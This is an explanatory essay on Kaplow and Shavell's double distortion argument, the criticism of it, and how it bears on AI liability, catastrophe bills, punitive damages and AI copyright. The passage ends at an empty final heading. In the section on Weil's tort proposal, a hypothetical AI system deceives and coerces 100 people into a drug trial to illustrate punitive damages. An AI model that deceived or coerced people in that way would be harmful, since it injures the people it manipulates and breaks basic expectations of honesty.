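# Kaplow and Shavell's double distortion argument and its use in debates on AI liability and AI windfalls

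## The argument that taxes redistribute better than legal rules

The double distortion argument is a position in law and economics, the field that studies legal rules by their effects on behaviour. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, professors at Harvard Law School, gave the argument its standard form in 1994. In their view, governments should redistribute income from richer to poorer people through the tax-and-transfer system, meaning income taxes and government payments to people, and should choose other legal rules, such as those on accidents, for their efficiency. Goldin and Liscow (2026), in *When Should the Legal System Help Redistribute Income?*, describe this as the answer traditionally associated with law and economics. The same choice arises with artificial intelligence, where a legislature could make AI companies pay extra for the harm they cause because they are rich, or could tax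 their wealth instead.

Income taxes discourage work because the state takes part of each extra dollar earned. Economists call the resulting loss the labour-leisure distortion. A government that wants more equality therefore redistributes less than it would if taxes did not discourage work. In *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor?*, Kaplow and Shavell (2000) ask whether courts and legislatures should close some of this gap by tilting other legal rules in favour of the poor. Their example is rich people's yachts that collide with the small boats of low-income fishermen. A court could make the yacht owners pay somewhat more than the damage they do. The owners would then sail a little too cautiously, but the fishermen would have more money, which looks like a good trade.

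Many legal scholars thought that legal rules should be used to redistribute income, or at least thought the question open. Anthony Kronman argued in 1980 that taxes and contract rules both reduce efficiency, so one can only choose between them case by case. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) quote him in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax* and reply that his comparison is incomplete. A legal rule that takes from the rich discourages work as much as a tax that takes the same amount, and it also distorts the activity it governs. These two effects give the "double-distortion" argument its name, which Dimick uses in the *Cornell Journal of Law and Public Policy*.

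### Efficient and redistributive rules

An efficient legal rule minimises the total cost of an activity. For accidents, that cost is spending on precautions plus the expected harm from accidents. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes it as x + p(x)h, where x is spending on precautions, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that spending, and h is the harm an accident does. Suppose $100 of brake repairs would prevent $150 of expected harm, and another $100 would prevent only $60 more. It is then efficient to spend the first $100 but not the second.

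Two liability rules can produce that level of care. Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. A driver then bears both x and p(x)h, and so has reason to minimize their sum. Under negligence, whoever causes harm pays only if they failed to take reasonable care. If courts set the standard of reasonable care at the efficient level, drivers will meet it, because less care would expose them to damages and more would cost them money without reducing their liability. But negligence, unlike strict liability, leads people to drive too much, because careful drivers do not pay for the accidents they still cause.

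A redistributive legal rule gives up some efficiency to move income from richer to poorer people. For instance, courts might set damages above the harm when the injurer is rich and below it when the injurer is poor. Rich people would then spend more on precautions than the precautions save, and poor people would spend too little. Such a rule also imposes an implicit tax, meaning the extra amount it costs a person as their income rises. Someone who gets a raise would owe more for the same accident, much as they would owe more income tax.

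### One extra percentage point

Kaplow and Shavell begin with an example in which high earners pay income tax at 30% and society would like to redistribute somewhat more. One option is a redistributive legal rule that moves another 1% of high earners' income to the poor. High earners then give up 31 cents of each extra dollar, 30 to the tax authority and 1 through the legal system. The alternative is to keep the efficient rule and raise the tax rate to 31%. High earners still give up 31 cents, so they work exactly as much as they would under the redistributive rule, and the government can still pass the extra cent to the poor. But nobody wastes money on excessive precautions or suffers accidents that cheap precautions would have prevented, and the government can distribute the savings.

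The argument depends on the claim that people care about how much of an extra dollar they keep, not about who takes the rest. If so, redistributing through legal rules instead of taxes doesn't avoid the labour-leisure distortion, because the redistribution itself causes it.

### The accident example in full

The 1994 article then works through a fuller case. Everyone engages in an activity that sometimes causes accidents. A person's accident costs are what they spend on care, plus the harm they suffer, plus the damages they pay, minus the damages they receive. Under the efficient rule, which here is strict liability, these come to an expected $1,000 for everyone. Under the redistributive rule they rise in a straight line from $500 for a person with no income to $2,000 for a person who earns $100,000:

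accident costs = $500 + 1.5% of income

People who earn less than $33,333 do better under this rule than under the efficient one, and people who earn more do worse. There is also an income tax of 20% on income above $10,000. Anyone below $10,000 receives 20% of the shortfall, so a person with no income gets $2,000. In one line:

old tax = 20% of income − $2,000

Adding the two gives everything a person loses to taxes and accidents under the redistributive rule, which is 21.5% of income minus $1,500. Kaplow and Shavell now bring in the efficient rule and look for a tax that leaves this total unchanged at every income. They find it by subtracting the $1,000 that accidents will cost each person under the efficient rule:

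new tax = 21.5% of income − $2,500

| Income | Old tax | Accident costs, redistributive rule | Total | New tax | Accident costs, efficient rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$2,000 | $500 | −$1,500 | −$2,500 | $1,000 | −$1,500 |
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $800 | $2,800 | $1,800 | $1,000 | $2,800 |
| $50,000 | $8,000 | $1,250 | $9,250 | $8,250 | $1,000 | $9,250 |
| $100,000 | $18,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $19,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 |

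The two totals match in every row. The open tax rate has risen from 20% to 21.5%, which on its own would discourage work, but the implicit tax of 1.5% is gone. A person still loses 21.5 cents of each extra dollar earned. Nobody has a reason to work more or less than before, and nobody is better or worse off.

The new tax, however, raises more revenue. Kaplow and Shavell suppose that incomes are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, so the average is $50,000. Average revenue is then $8,000 per person under the old tax and $8,250 under the new one. The extra $250 equals the waste that the redistributive rule caused. Accident costs averaged $1,250 under that rule and $1,000 under the efficient rule. The difference comes from excessive care by the rich and avoidable accidents among the poor, not from damages, which one person pays and another receives. If the government returns $250 to each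 person as a flat sum, everyone is $250 better off and their incentives don't change.

Outside the model, the claim that everyone gains is a slight exaggeration, as Kaplow and Shavell say in a footnote. A tax adjustment can compensate people at each income level on average, but within a level some would gain more than others, and a few might lose.

### The proof and its premises

The formal proof in the article's appendix, which needs four premises, repeats this construction for any redistributive damages schedule. The new tax equals the old tax, plus accident costs under the redistributive rule, minus accident costs under the efficient rule. A person with a given income then keeps the same amount in both regimes. Since this holds at every income, each person chooses to work as much as before, and total earnings stay the same. Accidents and precautions together now use fewer resources, and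 people keep what they kept before, so the savings must go to the government.

1. One government controls both the legal rule and the tax schedule. Kaplow and Shavell decline to discuss what courts may properly do in a democracy when the legislature redistributes too little. They do remark that courts could hardly redistribute much without legislators noticing, and that much legal reform is in the legislature's hands anyway.

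2. The government adjusts the tax when the rule changes. Weisbach (2024), in *Redistribution with Political Constraints*, identifies this as an assumption behind the result, and one that a number of commentators have questioned. The accident example shows how much hangs on it. If a legislature brought in the efficient rule and left the old 20% tax alone, a person with no income would lose $500 and a person earning $100,000 would gain $1,000.

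3. People respond to the implicit tax as they do to an open one. Kaplow and Shavell call this an empirical question. They find it plausible for any rule that moves a significant amount of money, since people need not know the law to notice its effects, such as high prices for the things rich people buy. If people do misjudge the implicit tax, they see no compelling reason to expect guesses that are too low rather than too high.

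4. People differ only in earning ability. Some produce more in an hour than others, but all have the same tastes and face the same costs of care. Income then captures every difference that matters for redistribution, and an income tax can reproduce whatever the legal rule did.

Critics have attacked these premises and have raised practical objections to the second in particular. Kaplow and Shavell regard many other assumptions as dispensable. They write that the result does not depend on the kind of activity, the form of the legal rule, the shape of the income tax or the spread of ability, and that it holds even if victims can take precautions too. Their model also assumes that people are indifferent to risk, that they do not work less when they receive a flat sum of cash, and that their care does not depend on their ability. Without these simplifications, the efficient rule is harder to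 work out and the rebate may have to be smaller than the waste avoided, but they maintain that switching to the efficient rule would still save resources. They stressed in 2000 that the existing income tax does not have to be the best possible one either. In the same article, they qualified the fourth premise by conceding that hidden differences in people's skill at avoiding accidents could justify a departure from the efficient rule, although the departure could as easily favour the rich as the poor.

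### Where the argument came from

The idea of cancelling a policy's distributive effects through the tax schedule is older than the 1994 article. Hylland and Zeckhauser applied it to government programmes in *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design* (1979). If a programme costs C and yields total benefits B, the government can raise each person's tax by exactly the benefit that people with that income receive, however the benefits are split among income groups. Everyone then faces the same choice between work and leisure as they would without the programme, and the split no longer matters. Programmes then differ only in their net benefit, B − C, so the government should pick the one with the largest, even if the poor get little of it directly, and redistribute through taxes.

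Hylland and Zeckhauser identified cases where this method fails. If benefits depend on a person's ability rather than their income, the offsetting tax doesn't work as intended. The tax authority observes only income, so an able person can work a little less, pay the offsetting tax of someone less able, and keep the full benefit. The method also fails when people with equal incomes get different benefits, because they owe the same income tax. Hylland and Zeckhauser also assumed that society makes "one grand decision" about taxes and programmes together. They conceded that where governments decide the two independently, a group that wants more equality should press for it in both.

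Shavell (1981), in *A Note on Efficiency vs. Distributional Equity in Legal Rulemaking*, extended the reasoning to liability rules. Assuming that the only obstacle to redistribution is the effect of income tax on work, he showed that a government could replace any liability rule that induces inefficient care with an efficient one, adjust the tax schedule to match, and make everyone better off. The 1994 article develops that model.

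Both build on a theorem about taxes on goods that Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1976. They proved that a government that cares about equality need not tax luxuries more heavily than necessities if it can freely set the income tax rate at each income, and if preferences are "separable" between work and goods. Separability means that the way people would divide a given after-tax income among goods does not depend on how much they work. Under these conditions, a special tax on luxuries discourages work no less than a steeper income tax that takes the same amount from the rich, and it also pushes them towards goods they like less. A redistributive legal rule resembles such a tax on the activity it governs, but it also leads to wasted precautions. Kaplow and Shavell call their result analogous to those on optimal taxation.

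Kaplow (2020), in *A Unified Perspective on Efficiency, Redistribution, and Public Policy*, states the reasoning in its most general form, as a two-step method for judging many kinds of reform. The first step combines the reform with a tax change that leaves people at every income exactly as well off as before. If the government then has a surplus, the reform is efficient. The second step considers any further tax change the legislature wants, which is purely redistributive and can be judged as such. In the accident example, the efficient rule together with the 21.5% tax leaves a surplus of $250 per person. Cutting the rate back to 20% would be a separate choice to redistribute less. If preferences are not separable, the analyst must also count the reform's effect on how much people work, and therefore on tax revenue, but the two steps still apply.

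### Yachts, excise taxes and leisure

A government that wants to take money from yacht owners can use an income tax, a liability rule or an excise tax, which is a tax on a particular good or activity. Kaplow and Shavell compare all three. A liability rule that makes yacht owners take excessive care causes three losses. The owners spend more on care than the care saves. Yachting becomes more expensive, so some owners who would rather sail take up golf. Owners' income also buys less, so they work less. An excise tax on yachts, combined with an efficient liability rule, avoids the excessive care but keeps the other two losses. An income tax leaves only the effect on work. Kaplow and Shavell therefore rank the income tax first, the excise tax second and the redistributive legal rule last. They note that the excise tax might be better than the income tax under a negligence rule. Careful owners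 do not pay for the accidents that remain, so there may be too much yachting, and a tax on yachts would then correct this as well as raise money.

The ranking can also change because one distortion can offset another, a point Kaplow and Shavell raised themselves. They accept Joseph Stiglitz's warning that "counting the number of distortions is no way to do welfare analysis". Income tax leads people to take too much leisure. Yachting takes a lot of time and makes leisure more attractive, so a rule that raises damages for yacht accidents makes leisure less attractive. Some yacht owners would then work more, which would partly undo the harm from the income tax and let the government redistribute more for the same loss of efficiency.

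This is a real exception, but it gives little support to tilting the law towards the poor. It depends on whether an activity uses up leisure time or frees time for work, not on how rich the participants are. Private jets to holiday resorts may save rich people time, and the same reasoning could then justify a rule that favours jet owners. If libraries make leisure more pleasant, this reasoning also justifies harsher liability in connection with libraries, even if rich and poor use them equally. Kaplow and Shavell add that in any of these cases a tax or subsidy on the activity would usually work better than a change in liability, because it would not change the incentives to take care.

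### How much to redistribute

The argument is about how to redistribute, not how much. Hylland and Zeckhauser's proof works for almost any social goal, from maximizing total welfare to maximizing the welfare of the worst-off person. In a 2001 passage that *Redistributing Optimally* quotes, Kaplow and Shavell take no position on how equal incomes should be. Someone who wants far more equality than any country has now can accept the argument and conclude that income taxes should be much steeper.

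Kaplow and Shavell still see a use for studying how legal rules affect distribution. People who set tax policy need to know which rules favour the rich so that they can offset the effect. An efficient rule can also depend on income. A victim who loses future earnings has lost more if those earnings were high, so damages should be higher. Under negligence, the standard of care may vary with income too. Kaplow and Shavell imagine a precaution that takes an hour and prevents $15 of expected accident costs. The efficient standard would require it of a person who could otherwise earn $10 in that hour, but not of a person who could earn $20, unless the higher earner can pay someone else to do it.

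## Where critics say the argument fails

Most critics accept the algebra of the 1994 proof but dispute its premises that people differ only in earning ability, that they respond to an implicit tax as they do to an explicit one, and that the government adjusts taxes when legal rules change. Some also argue that certain legal rules can redistribute money more efficiently than taxes can.

### People differ in more than earning ability

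In the 1994 model, everyone who faces the same damages takes the same care and runs the same risk of causing an accident. *Taxes Versus Legal Rules as Instruments for Equity* (Sanchirico 1997) keeps most of that model but lets people differ in how well their care works. A clumsy person is then worse off than a deft person with the same income, because precautions and accidents together cost the clumsy person more. An income tax can't correct this, since both owe the same tax. But accidents provide some information about who is clumsy.

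Suppose everyone earns $50,000. Half of them are clumsy, with a 10% chance of causing an accident each year, and half are deft, with a 2% chance. Each accident does $10,000 of harm, which is equally likely to fall on anyone, and the efficient rule makes the injurer pay all of it. If damages fall to $9,000, then before anyone changes their behaviour, a clumsy person expects to pay $100 less a year and a deft person $20 less. Each also expects to lose $60 a year as a possible victim, because $1,000 of the harm from each accident now goes uncompensated. The clumsy person ends up $40 ahead and the deft person $40 behind.

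Lower damages also weaken the incentive to take care, but a small cut causes little waste. Under the efficient rule, the last dollar people spend on care prevents exactly a dollar of harm, so a small cut leads them to give up only precautions that were barely worth taking. Halving the cut halves the transfer but reduces the waste to about a quarter. Sanchirico describes this by saying that "mountains are flat at the top". Anyone who cares about equality should therefore want some departure from the efficient rule, even alongside the best possible income tax.

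Kaplow and Shavell accept Sanchirico's logic but deny that it supports favouring the poor, because it favours the clumsy, who may be rich. If yacht owners differ in clumsiness and the fishermen they hit do not, the logic implies that damages should be lower. Lower damages would help clumsy yacht owners at the expense of other yacht owners, and a steeper income tax would compensate the fishermen. If only the fishermen differ in clumsiness, the logic implies that damages should be higher.

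To decide whether to raise or lower damages, a lawmaker would have to know how skill at avoiding accidents is related to earning ability, and neither is observable. Sanchirico mostly assumes that the two go together. Kaplow and Shavell find the opposite at least as plausible, because an hour spent on care costs a lawyer who earns $400 an hour 20 times as much as it costs a worker who earns $20. They add that if the ideal adjustment is small, a lawmaker could easily overshoot it and do more harm than good. *Reducing Inequality on the Cheap* (Liscow 2014) reports Sanchirico's later reply that little is known about the best income tax either, and that uncertainty does not make inaction the best policy. But a government at least knows that a higher tax rate on high incomes takes money from rich people, while it may not know which way to adjust damages.

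Sanchirico (2001), in *Deconstructing the New Efficiency Rationale*, also questions how much the proof covers. A court might set higher damages for richer defendants, which works like an income tax. Or a legislature might consider the gap between rich and poor when it sets a single level of damages for everyone, so that a person's damages don't rise with their income. Sanchirico thinks the double distortion argument applies only to the court's approach, and so doesn't justify the advice to ignore distribution altogether. Kaplow and Shavell reply that the argument is more general, and cite a proof that Kaplow published in 1996. A uniform rule can still impose an implicit tax if it governs an activity, such as yachting, that people take up as they get richer. This reply works if people with the same income behave alike, the premise that Sanchirico rejects.

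Differences between people also complicate the tax that would replace a redistributive legal rule, since a single tax schedule can't compensate everyone exactly. A separate tax for each person could, but in *Revisiting the Roles of Legal Rules and Tax Rules in Income Redistribution*, Avraham, Fortus and Logue (2004) call such a tax impossible to implement, because the tax authority would need to know what each person spent on care, how much harm they caused and how accident-prone they were. They still generally prefer taxes as the main way to reduce inequality. A legal rule moves money only between the people it affects, and people who deal with each other by contract can often cancel its effect by changing the price.

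Differences between people therefore limit where the theorem applies but do not refute it. The efficient rule may not be the best one, and switching to it may leave some people worse off. But a court that knows only which party is poorer still has no reason to adjust the rule in that party's favour.

### People may not notice an implicit tax

Jolls (1998), in *Behavioral Economics Analysis of Redistributive Legal Rules*, compares a $10,000 tax on high earners with a legal rule that gives them a 2% chance of having to pay an extra $500,000 in damages. The expected cost is the same, so both discourage work equally in Kaplow and Shavell's 1994 model, but Jolls expects the legal rule to discourage it less.

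One reason is optimism. Most people think they are less likely than the average person to cause a car accident or face a lawsuit. A high earner who puts the risk at 1% instead of 2% will treat the rule like a tax of $5,000. The other reason is "mental accounting", which means treating money differently according to the budget it comes from. Jolls cites an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a play that costs $10. Of the people who imagined losing a $10 bill on the way in, 88% would still buy a ticket, but only 46% of those who imagined losing a ticket they had already bought would buy another. Jolls suggests that people subtract taxes directly from what they earn, but think of damages as the cost of having caused an accident.

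Jolls rejects Kaplow and Shavell's 1994 remark that people could as easily overestimate an implicit tax as underestimate it. People do overestimate vivid, much-publicised risks such as nuclear accidents and toxic waste, but firms usually bear the liability for those. Individuals become liable mainly through car accidents, and people underestimate that risk.

Jolls's case has limits, most of which she points out. It is limited to individuals, because competition may drive out firms that misjudge their costs. Insurance turns much of an uncertain liability into regular premiums, and if insurers' overheads are high enough, the legal rule could discourage work more than the tax would. Some uncertainty remains, though, because many drivers have too little insurance to cover a serious injury. People might also start to notice the implicit tax if the government redistributed a lot of money through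 legal rules. Jolls had no direct evidence on how much people work under either system, and called the question empirical.

Even if Jolls is right, the redistributive rule is better only if its benefit outweighs its waste. In Kaplow and Shavell's accident example, the rule imposed an implicit tax of 1.5% and wasted $250 per person. If people noticed only half of that tax, they would work as if their total tax rate were 20.75% instead of 21.5%. The gain from this extra work would have to exceed $250 per person. Optimism also makes drivers too careless, which may call for higher damages, but Jolls notes that damages raised for that reason are efficient, not redistributive.

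The theorem fails when people underestimate an implicit tax by a large enough margin, but nobody in this debate has shown how often that happens. A government that relied on this underestimation would be exploiting its citizens' mistakes, and Jolls asks whether that would be proper.

### Some legal rules may cost less than taxes

Liscow starts from a much-cited estimate that an extra dollar of tax wastes between 17 and 56 cents, or about a third of a dollar. As a rule of thumb, Liscow prefers a legal rule to a tax if the rule wastes less than a third of what it redistributes. This test alone would be open to Kaplow and Shavell's objection that redistributive legal rules discourage work too. Liscow tries to avoid that problem by choosing rules according to the average incomes of large groups, so that no individual's income affects what they owe.

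The main example is a state where rich people own polluting factories and poor people live beside them. The legislature must choose between negligence and strict liability, either of which leads factories to reduce pollution to the efficient level. Suppose the remaining pollution does $1 million of harm a year. Under negligence the neighbours bear that harm, and under strict liability the owners pay them $1 million. An owner who earns more elsewhere owes no more in damages. Moving $1 million through taxes would waste about $330,000. Liscow calls redistribution through the liability rule a "zero distortion".

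Both rules here are efficient, so the case does not contradict the theorem, which concerns rules that give up efficiency. Jolls observes that even people who want legal rules to be efficient can apparently let distribution decide between two efficient rules. Strict liability may also be the more efficient rule once the number of factories can change, because negligence leads to too many factories, just as it leads to too much driving. Liscow agrees that making owners pay the full cost would only improve matters. The hard cases are rules that charge owners more than the harm they do, such as a right for neighbours to shut a factory down unless the owner pays whatever they ask.

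Liscow gives six conditions that make legal rules more attractive:

1. The two sides differ greatly in income. A rule for all factories works badly if some belong to their workers and pollute rich people's holiday homes. Separate rules for smaller groups would be better targeted, but in a small group each member's income affects the average, and the rule starts to resemble an income tax.
2. People rarely change groups. If owners have to pay more than the harm they do, investors will build too few factories, and the prospect of payment may attract people to live next to them.
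3. The money moves before behaviour changes. Owners might start paying at once, while factories wear out over many years.
4. The cost stays where the law puts it. A factory can't pass its costs on to neighbours who neither work for it nor buy from it. But when the law required employers to accommodate disabled workers, employers hired fewer of them. Taxes and transfers have similar problems. One study found that each dollar of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US subsidy for low-paid work, raised after-tax incomes by only 73 cents, because it drew more people into work and pushed wages down.
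5. The parties can bargain cheaply. A factory and its neighbours can negotiate their way out of a wasteful rule, but drivers can't negotiate with everyone they might hit.
6. Society cares more about helping some poor people than about treating all poor people alike. Only those who live near a factory would get the money.

In *When Should the Legal System Help Redistribute Income?*, Goldin and Liscow use the economics of optimal taxation to identify four exceptions to the argument. The best legal rule may be inefficient when preferences or behaviour vary with income, when people do not fully notice the incentives that a rule creates, when people evade or avoid income tax, or when the regulated activity itself generates income. The first two resemble Sanchirico's and Jolls's objections. The third arises because someone who hides their income from the tax authority may still have to pay damages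 when their yacht hits a boat. The fourth arises because income tax already discourages activities that generate income, so a liability rule that would be efficient without taxes may discourage them too much. That could justify leniency towards a rich business owner. Like Liscow's six conditions, these exceptions limit where the theorem applies, and applying each one requires evidence about the activity in question.

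Goldin and Liscow add that institutional and political factors can make legal rules more or less attractive, and Jolls mentions some on each side. Lawyers' fees and other expenses use up much of what defendants pay, and liability rules are imprecise, since some drivers are poor and some pedestrians are rich. On the other hand, judges may be closer than legislators to what society wants, or legislators may fail to adjust taxes when courts adopt efficient rules that hurt the poor.

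### The tax may never be adjusted

The theorem compares a redistributive rule with an efficient rule plus a new tax. If the legislature never enacts the tax, the efficient rule may make poor people poorer, as it would in the accident example. A judge can choose the efficient rule but can't make the legislature compensate those who lose from it.

Weisbach describes three recent versions of this objection. Lee Fennell and Richard McAdams argue that changing taxes takes political effort, since supporters have to draft bills, build coalitions and overcome vetoes. Alex Raskolnikov examined US policies on trade, immigration, antitrust, labour and the environment, and found that many had unexpectedly hurt the less well-off and that there was little targeted compensation. Liscow, in later work, argues that voters regard their pre-tax income as their own and resist giving it up, but object less to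 a legal rule that keeps the money from reaching them. If this is right, legal rules could achieve redistribution that voters would never accept as a tax, and a ban on redistributive rules would reduce redistribution rather than make it more efficient. Scott Shapiro and Edward McClennen, whom Sanchirico quotes, say the efficiency-only proposal belongs to "ideal" political theory unless political systems change radically.

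Kaplow and Shavell replied in 1994 that legislators would notice if courts redistributed on a large scale, and could undo it. This is a good answer if the legislature has decided how much inequality it will accept and can enforce that decision. It is weaker if the legislature is deadlocked, because legislators who can't agree on a tax to offset an efficient rule may also fail to agree on one to offset a redistributive rule.

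Weisbach argues that the US Congress is not deadlocked on taxes. It passed 62 major income tax laws between 1980 and 2019, usually with official estimates of how each would affect different income groups. Taxes and transfers also redistributed more over time. Between 1979 and 2014, the pre-tax income of the poorest half grew by 27% per person, but their income after taxes and transfers grew by 59%. For the richest 1%, the figures were 157% and 105%. Weisbach adds that Raskolnikov was wrong to look for a separate tax change to match each policy. If one new rule moves $100 from rich to poor and another moves $70 back, the tax system has to offset only the remaining $30.

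These figures show that Congress can change taxes and has increased redistribution, but not that it offsets the effects of legal rules, since new technology and foreign trade may have caused much of the rise in inequality. Weisbach concedes that the data cannot separate these causes, and concludes only that the data fit the theorem's assumption better than its opposite.

Weisbach then argues that even if the critics are right about taxes, legal rules would be a poor substitute. If one party can use them to help the poor, the other can use them to help the rich. Suppose that 55 inefficient rules favour the poor and 45 favour the rich, and that all have effects of the same size. The net redistribution is equal to that of ten rules, but society bears the waste of all 100. This assumes that each party adds new rules instead of repealing its opponents' inefficient ones, which would remove the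 waste along with the redistribution.

It is also hard to tell whom a legal rule helps. The committee that advises Congress on taxes employs 27 economists to estimate the effects of tax bills, but courts have nothing comparable. In 1965, in *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture*, a US appeals court held that judges could refuse to enforce harsh credit terms that a shop had imposed on its customers. Scholars still disagree about whether such decisions help poor customers or make it harder for them to get credit. Some efficient rules also favour the rich, so using them to redistribute would mean weakening them. Weisbach's example is air pollution control, which has brought the United States benefits worth about 23 times its cost. The best estimates suggest that, once costs are counted, it benefits the rich more than the poor.

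Under the political objection, the theorem remains true but has no practical application where taxes do not adjust. Weisbach accepts that the United States may have been in this position between 1895 and 1913, when the income tax was unconstitutional and redistributive legal rules might have been the best option available. For the present, Raskolnikov proposes looking for rules that hurt the less well-off and bring little or doubtful gain in efficiency, a more modest aim than a general tilt towards the poor. Many professional licensing requirements may fit that description. Weisbach wants a strong norm against redistributing through legal rules, but agrees that lawmakers should be cautious about enacting rules of this kind.

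## What the argument implies for AI liability rules

Most proposals to make AI companies liable for harm do not redistribute income in the sense that Kaplow and Shavell criticise. A developer that pays for the harm its system causes bears a cost of its own activity, as drivers do under strict liability, the efficient rule in the 1994 accident example. The double distortion argument applies only when a rule sets damages above or below the harm in order to move money from richer people to poorer ones.

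Few if any writers on AI liability seem to have used the 1994 article. Those who take an economic approach tend to rely on the theory of accidents instead. For example, *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) cites Shavell's 2004 textbook for the aim of minimising the combined cost of care and injuries. How the argument about redistribution applies to AI liability therefore mostly has to be inferred.

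### Damages equal to the harm and damages above it

A hypothetical AI system would cause $10 million of expected harm if its developer took no precautions. Testing would cost $3 million and reduce the expected harm to $4 million. Monitoring the system after release would cost another $3 million and reduce the expected harm further, to $2 million.

| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total cost | Developer's cost if damages equal harm | Developer's cost if damages are doubled |
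|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10m | $10m | $10m | $20m |
| Testing | $3m | $4m | $7m | $7m | $11m |
| Testing and monitoring | $6m | $2m | $8m | $8m | $10m |

If damages equal the harm, the developer only tests the system, which is also the least expensive outcome for society. If courts double the damages because the developer is rich, it also adds monitoring, which costs $3 million and prevents only $2 million of harm. Victims, who previously received exactly what they lost, now lose $2 million and receive $4 million. The developer's costs rise from $7 million to $10 million while victims gain only $2 million, so $1 million is wasted. A $3 million tax on the developer's owners could have transferred the full amount.

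The table also shows that a developer that owed nothing would save $3 million by skipping the tests, while expected harm would rise by $6 million. The double distortion argument therefore does not support exempting AI companies from liability as a way of helping them.

Damages above the harm are redistributive when they are based on who is rich, but they can also be based on the risk. If only half the victims can trace their injuries to the system and sue, doubling the damages makes the developer's expected payment equal to the whole harm. Chen and colleagues model AI products that also carry a risk of disasters too large for full liability to be practical. They find that setting damages above the actual harm in ordinary accidents can increase social welfare, because developers then give their systems less autonomy.

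### Proposals that aim to prevent harm

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It would make developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable for catastrophes, such as those that kill at least 100 people or destroy at least $1 billion of property. Coverage depends on what a model can do and how much computing power was used to train it, not on the developer's profits, and a rich developer would owe no more than a poor one for the same disaster. The institute defends the bill on grounds of incentives and compensation. It argues that liability would encourage developers to make models safe before release, and that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is held inside the developers' labs.

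The bill also protects smaller companies that build on these models. It exempts them from the new strict liability and cancels contracts that would make them reimburse the developer. The institute justifies this by arguing that these companies can do little to test or fix the underlying model. If so, the exemption is efficient, because it leaves the cost with the company that can reduce the risk. The exemption is harder to defend when a smaller company could have prevented a disaster cheaply by supervising the system, but victims could still sue that company for negligence.

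A catastrophe could cost far more than any developer or insurer can pay. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In Weil's example, an AI system deceives and coerces 100 people into joining a drug trial, where each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

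If a developer pays $20 million for a $100,000 injury, the amount depends on the risk the developer took, not on the developer's wealth or the victims' poverty, so the payment is not redistribution, though it may look like it. The developer would have the same incentive if the state kept the punitive part.

The sum matches the risk only if a smaller accident is certain to happen first and reach court. If the chance of that were one in ten, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the award would need to be ten times larger. Weil acknowledges that the scheme works badly if such smaller accidents are unlikely. The scheme also depends on juries. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan wondered whether juries might "stick it to the bigger party". Weil replied that rough estimates are good enough as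 long as juries are not biased in one direction. If juries regularly awarded more against richer companies, that would be such a bias, and the double distortion argument would apply.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence, partly because it takes better account of benefits that developers do not capture. Suppose the system in the table earns its developer $5 million and gives other people $6 million in free benefits. With testing, its benefits of $11 million exceed its costs of $7 million. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $2 million by releasing the system, so it would not release it. Under negligence, the developer would spend $3 million on testing, owe nothing for the remaining harm and keep $2 million.

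Weil would rather keep strict liability and reward such benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes. In this example, a subsidy of slightly more than $2 million would persuade the developer to release the system, and the developer would still pay for the harm. This resembles Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, since it uses liability to control harm and public money to encourage the benefits. It also has the same weakness, because the government may never pay the subsidy.

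### Proposals that aim to help particular workers

Copyright law provides a clearer example of a distributive proposal. US courts and the Copyright Office require a human author, so they deny copyright to works that AI generates on its own. Tang (2025), in *Intellectual Property Law as Labor Policy*, finds the usual reasons for this rule weak, since the law already treats a company as the author when its employees write something. Tang would keep the rule to protect creative workers. If film studios could own AI-generated scripts, they would have cheaper labour and a stronger position when negotiating with writers. Tang says that efficiency should not be the sole goal of intellectual property law, but does not want workers' interests to replace its other goals.

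Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Copyright Should Not Protect Artists From Artificial Intelligence*, reject this kind of reasoning. They argue that using copyright to make AI companies pay for the works they train on would be a poor form of welfare. It would help artists but not, for instance, the customer service workers whom chatbots replace. It would also slow AI development by charging AI companies in particular, and make it harder for everyone to use new ideas. They prefer a universal basic income funded by general taxes.

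Goldstein and Salib's conclusion is close to Kaplow and Shavell's, although they don't mention them. Benoliel (2007), writing about copyright and file sharing, also preferred taxes and welfare programmes, and did cite Kaplow and Shavell. Goldstein and Salib say that a basic income avoids distortion, but the taxes that pay for it would discourage work. The double distortion argument suggests that copyright payments would discourage work too if AI companies passed them on in higher prices, because people's wages would buy less.

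Tang's rule may still be efficient. Goldstein and Salib agree that AI-generated works don't need copyright, because an AI model can write a new poem for about a cent without the incentive of a monopoly. If they are right, the rule helps creative workers without giving up anything of value. Other scholars, whom Tang cites, argue that some AI-generated works require large investments and would not exist without copyright. If so, the rule would give up those works to protect workers' incomes, and Kaplow and Shavell's objection would apply.

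The double distortion argument would apply more obviously to two other rules. One would raise damages with the developer's wealth, which neither Weil nor the Future of Life Institute proposes. The other would impose liability for jobs that AI lawfully replaces. Proposals to deal with job losses generally seem to use taxes instead. Ahn (2024), in *Navigating the future of work*, suggests a tax on companies that use autonomous AI and robots, with revenue that could support displaced workers. An article in The Sling proposes taxing firms in industries that impose large social costs, and lists job losses alongside pollution as examples of those costs.

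The comparison with pollution is imperfect because when AI translation replaces a translator, much of what the translator loses goes to customers, who now pay less. Nobody gains in this way from the illness that pollution causes. A developer liable for the lost wages would pay for the translator's loss without receiving the customers' gain, and might hold back a product that does more good than harm. Translators may still deserve help, but the double distortion argument implies that it should come from the tax-and-transfer system.

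### Who ends up paying

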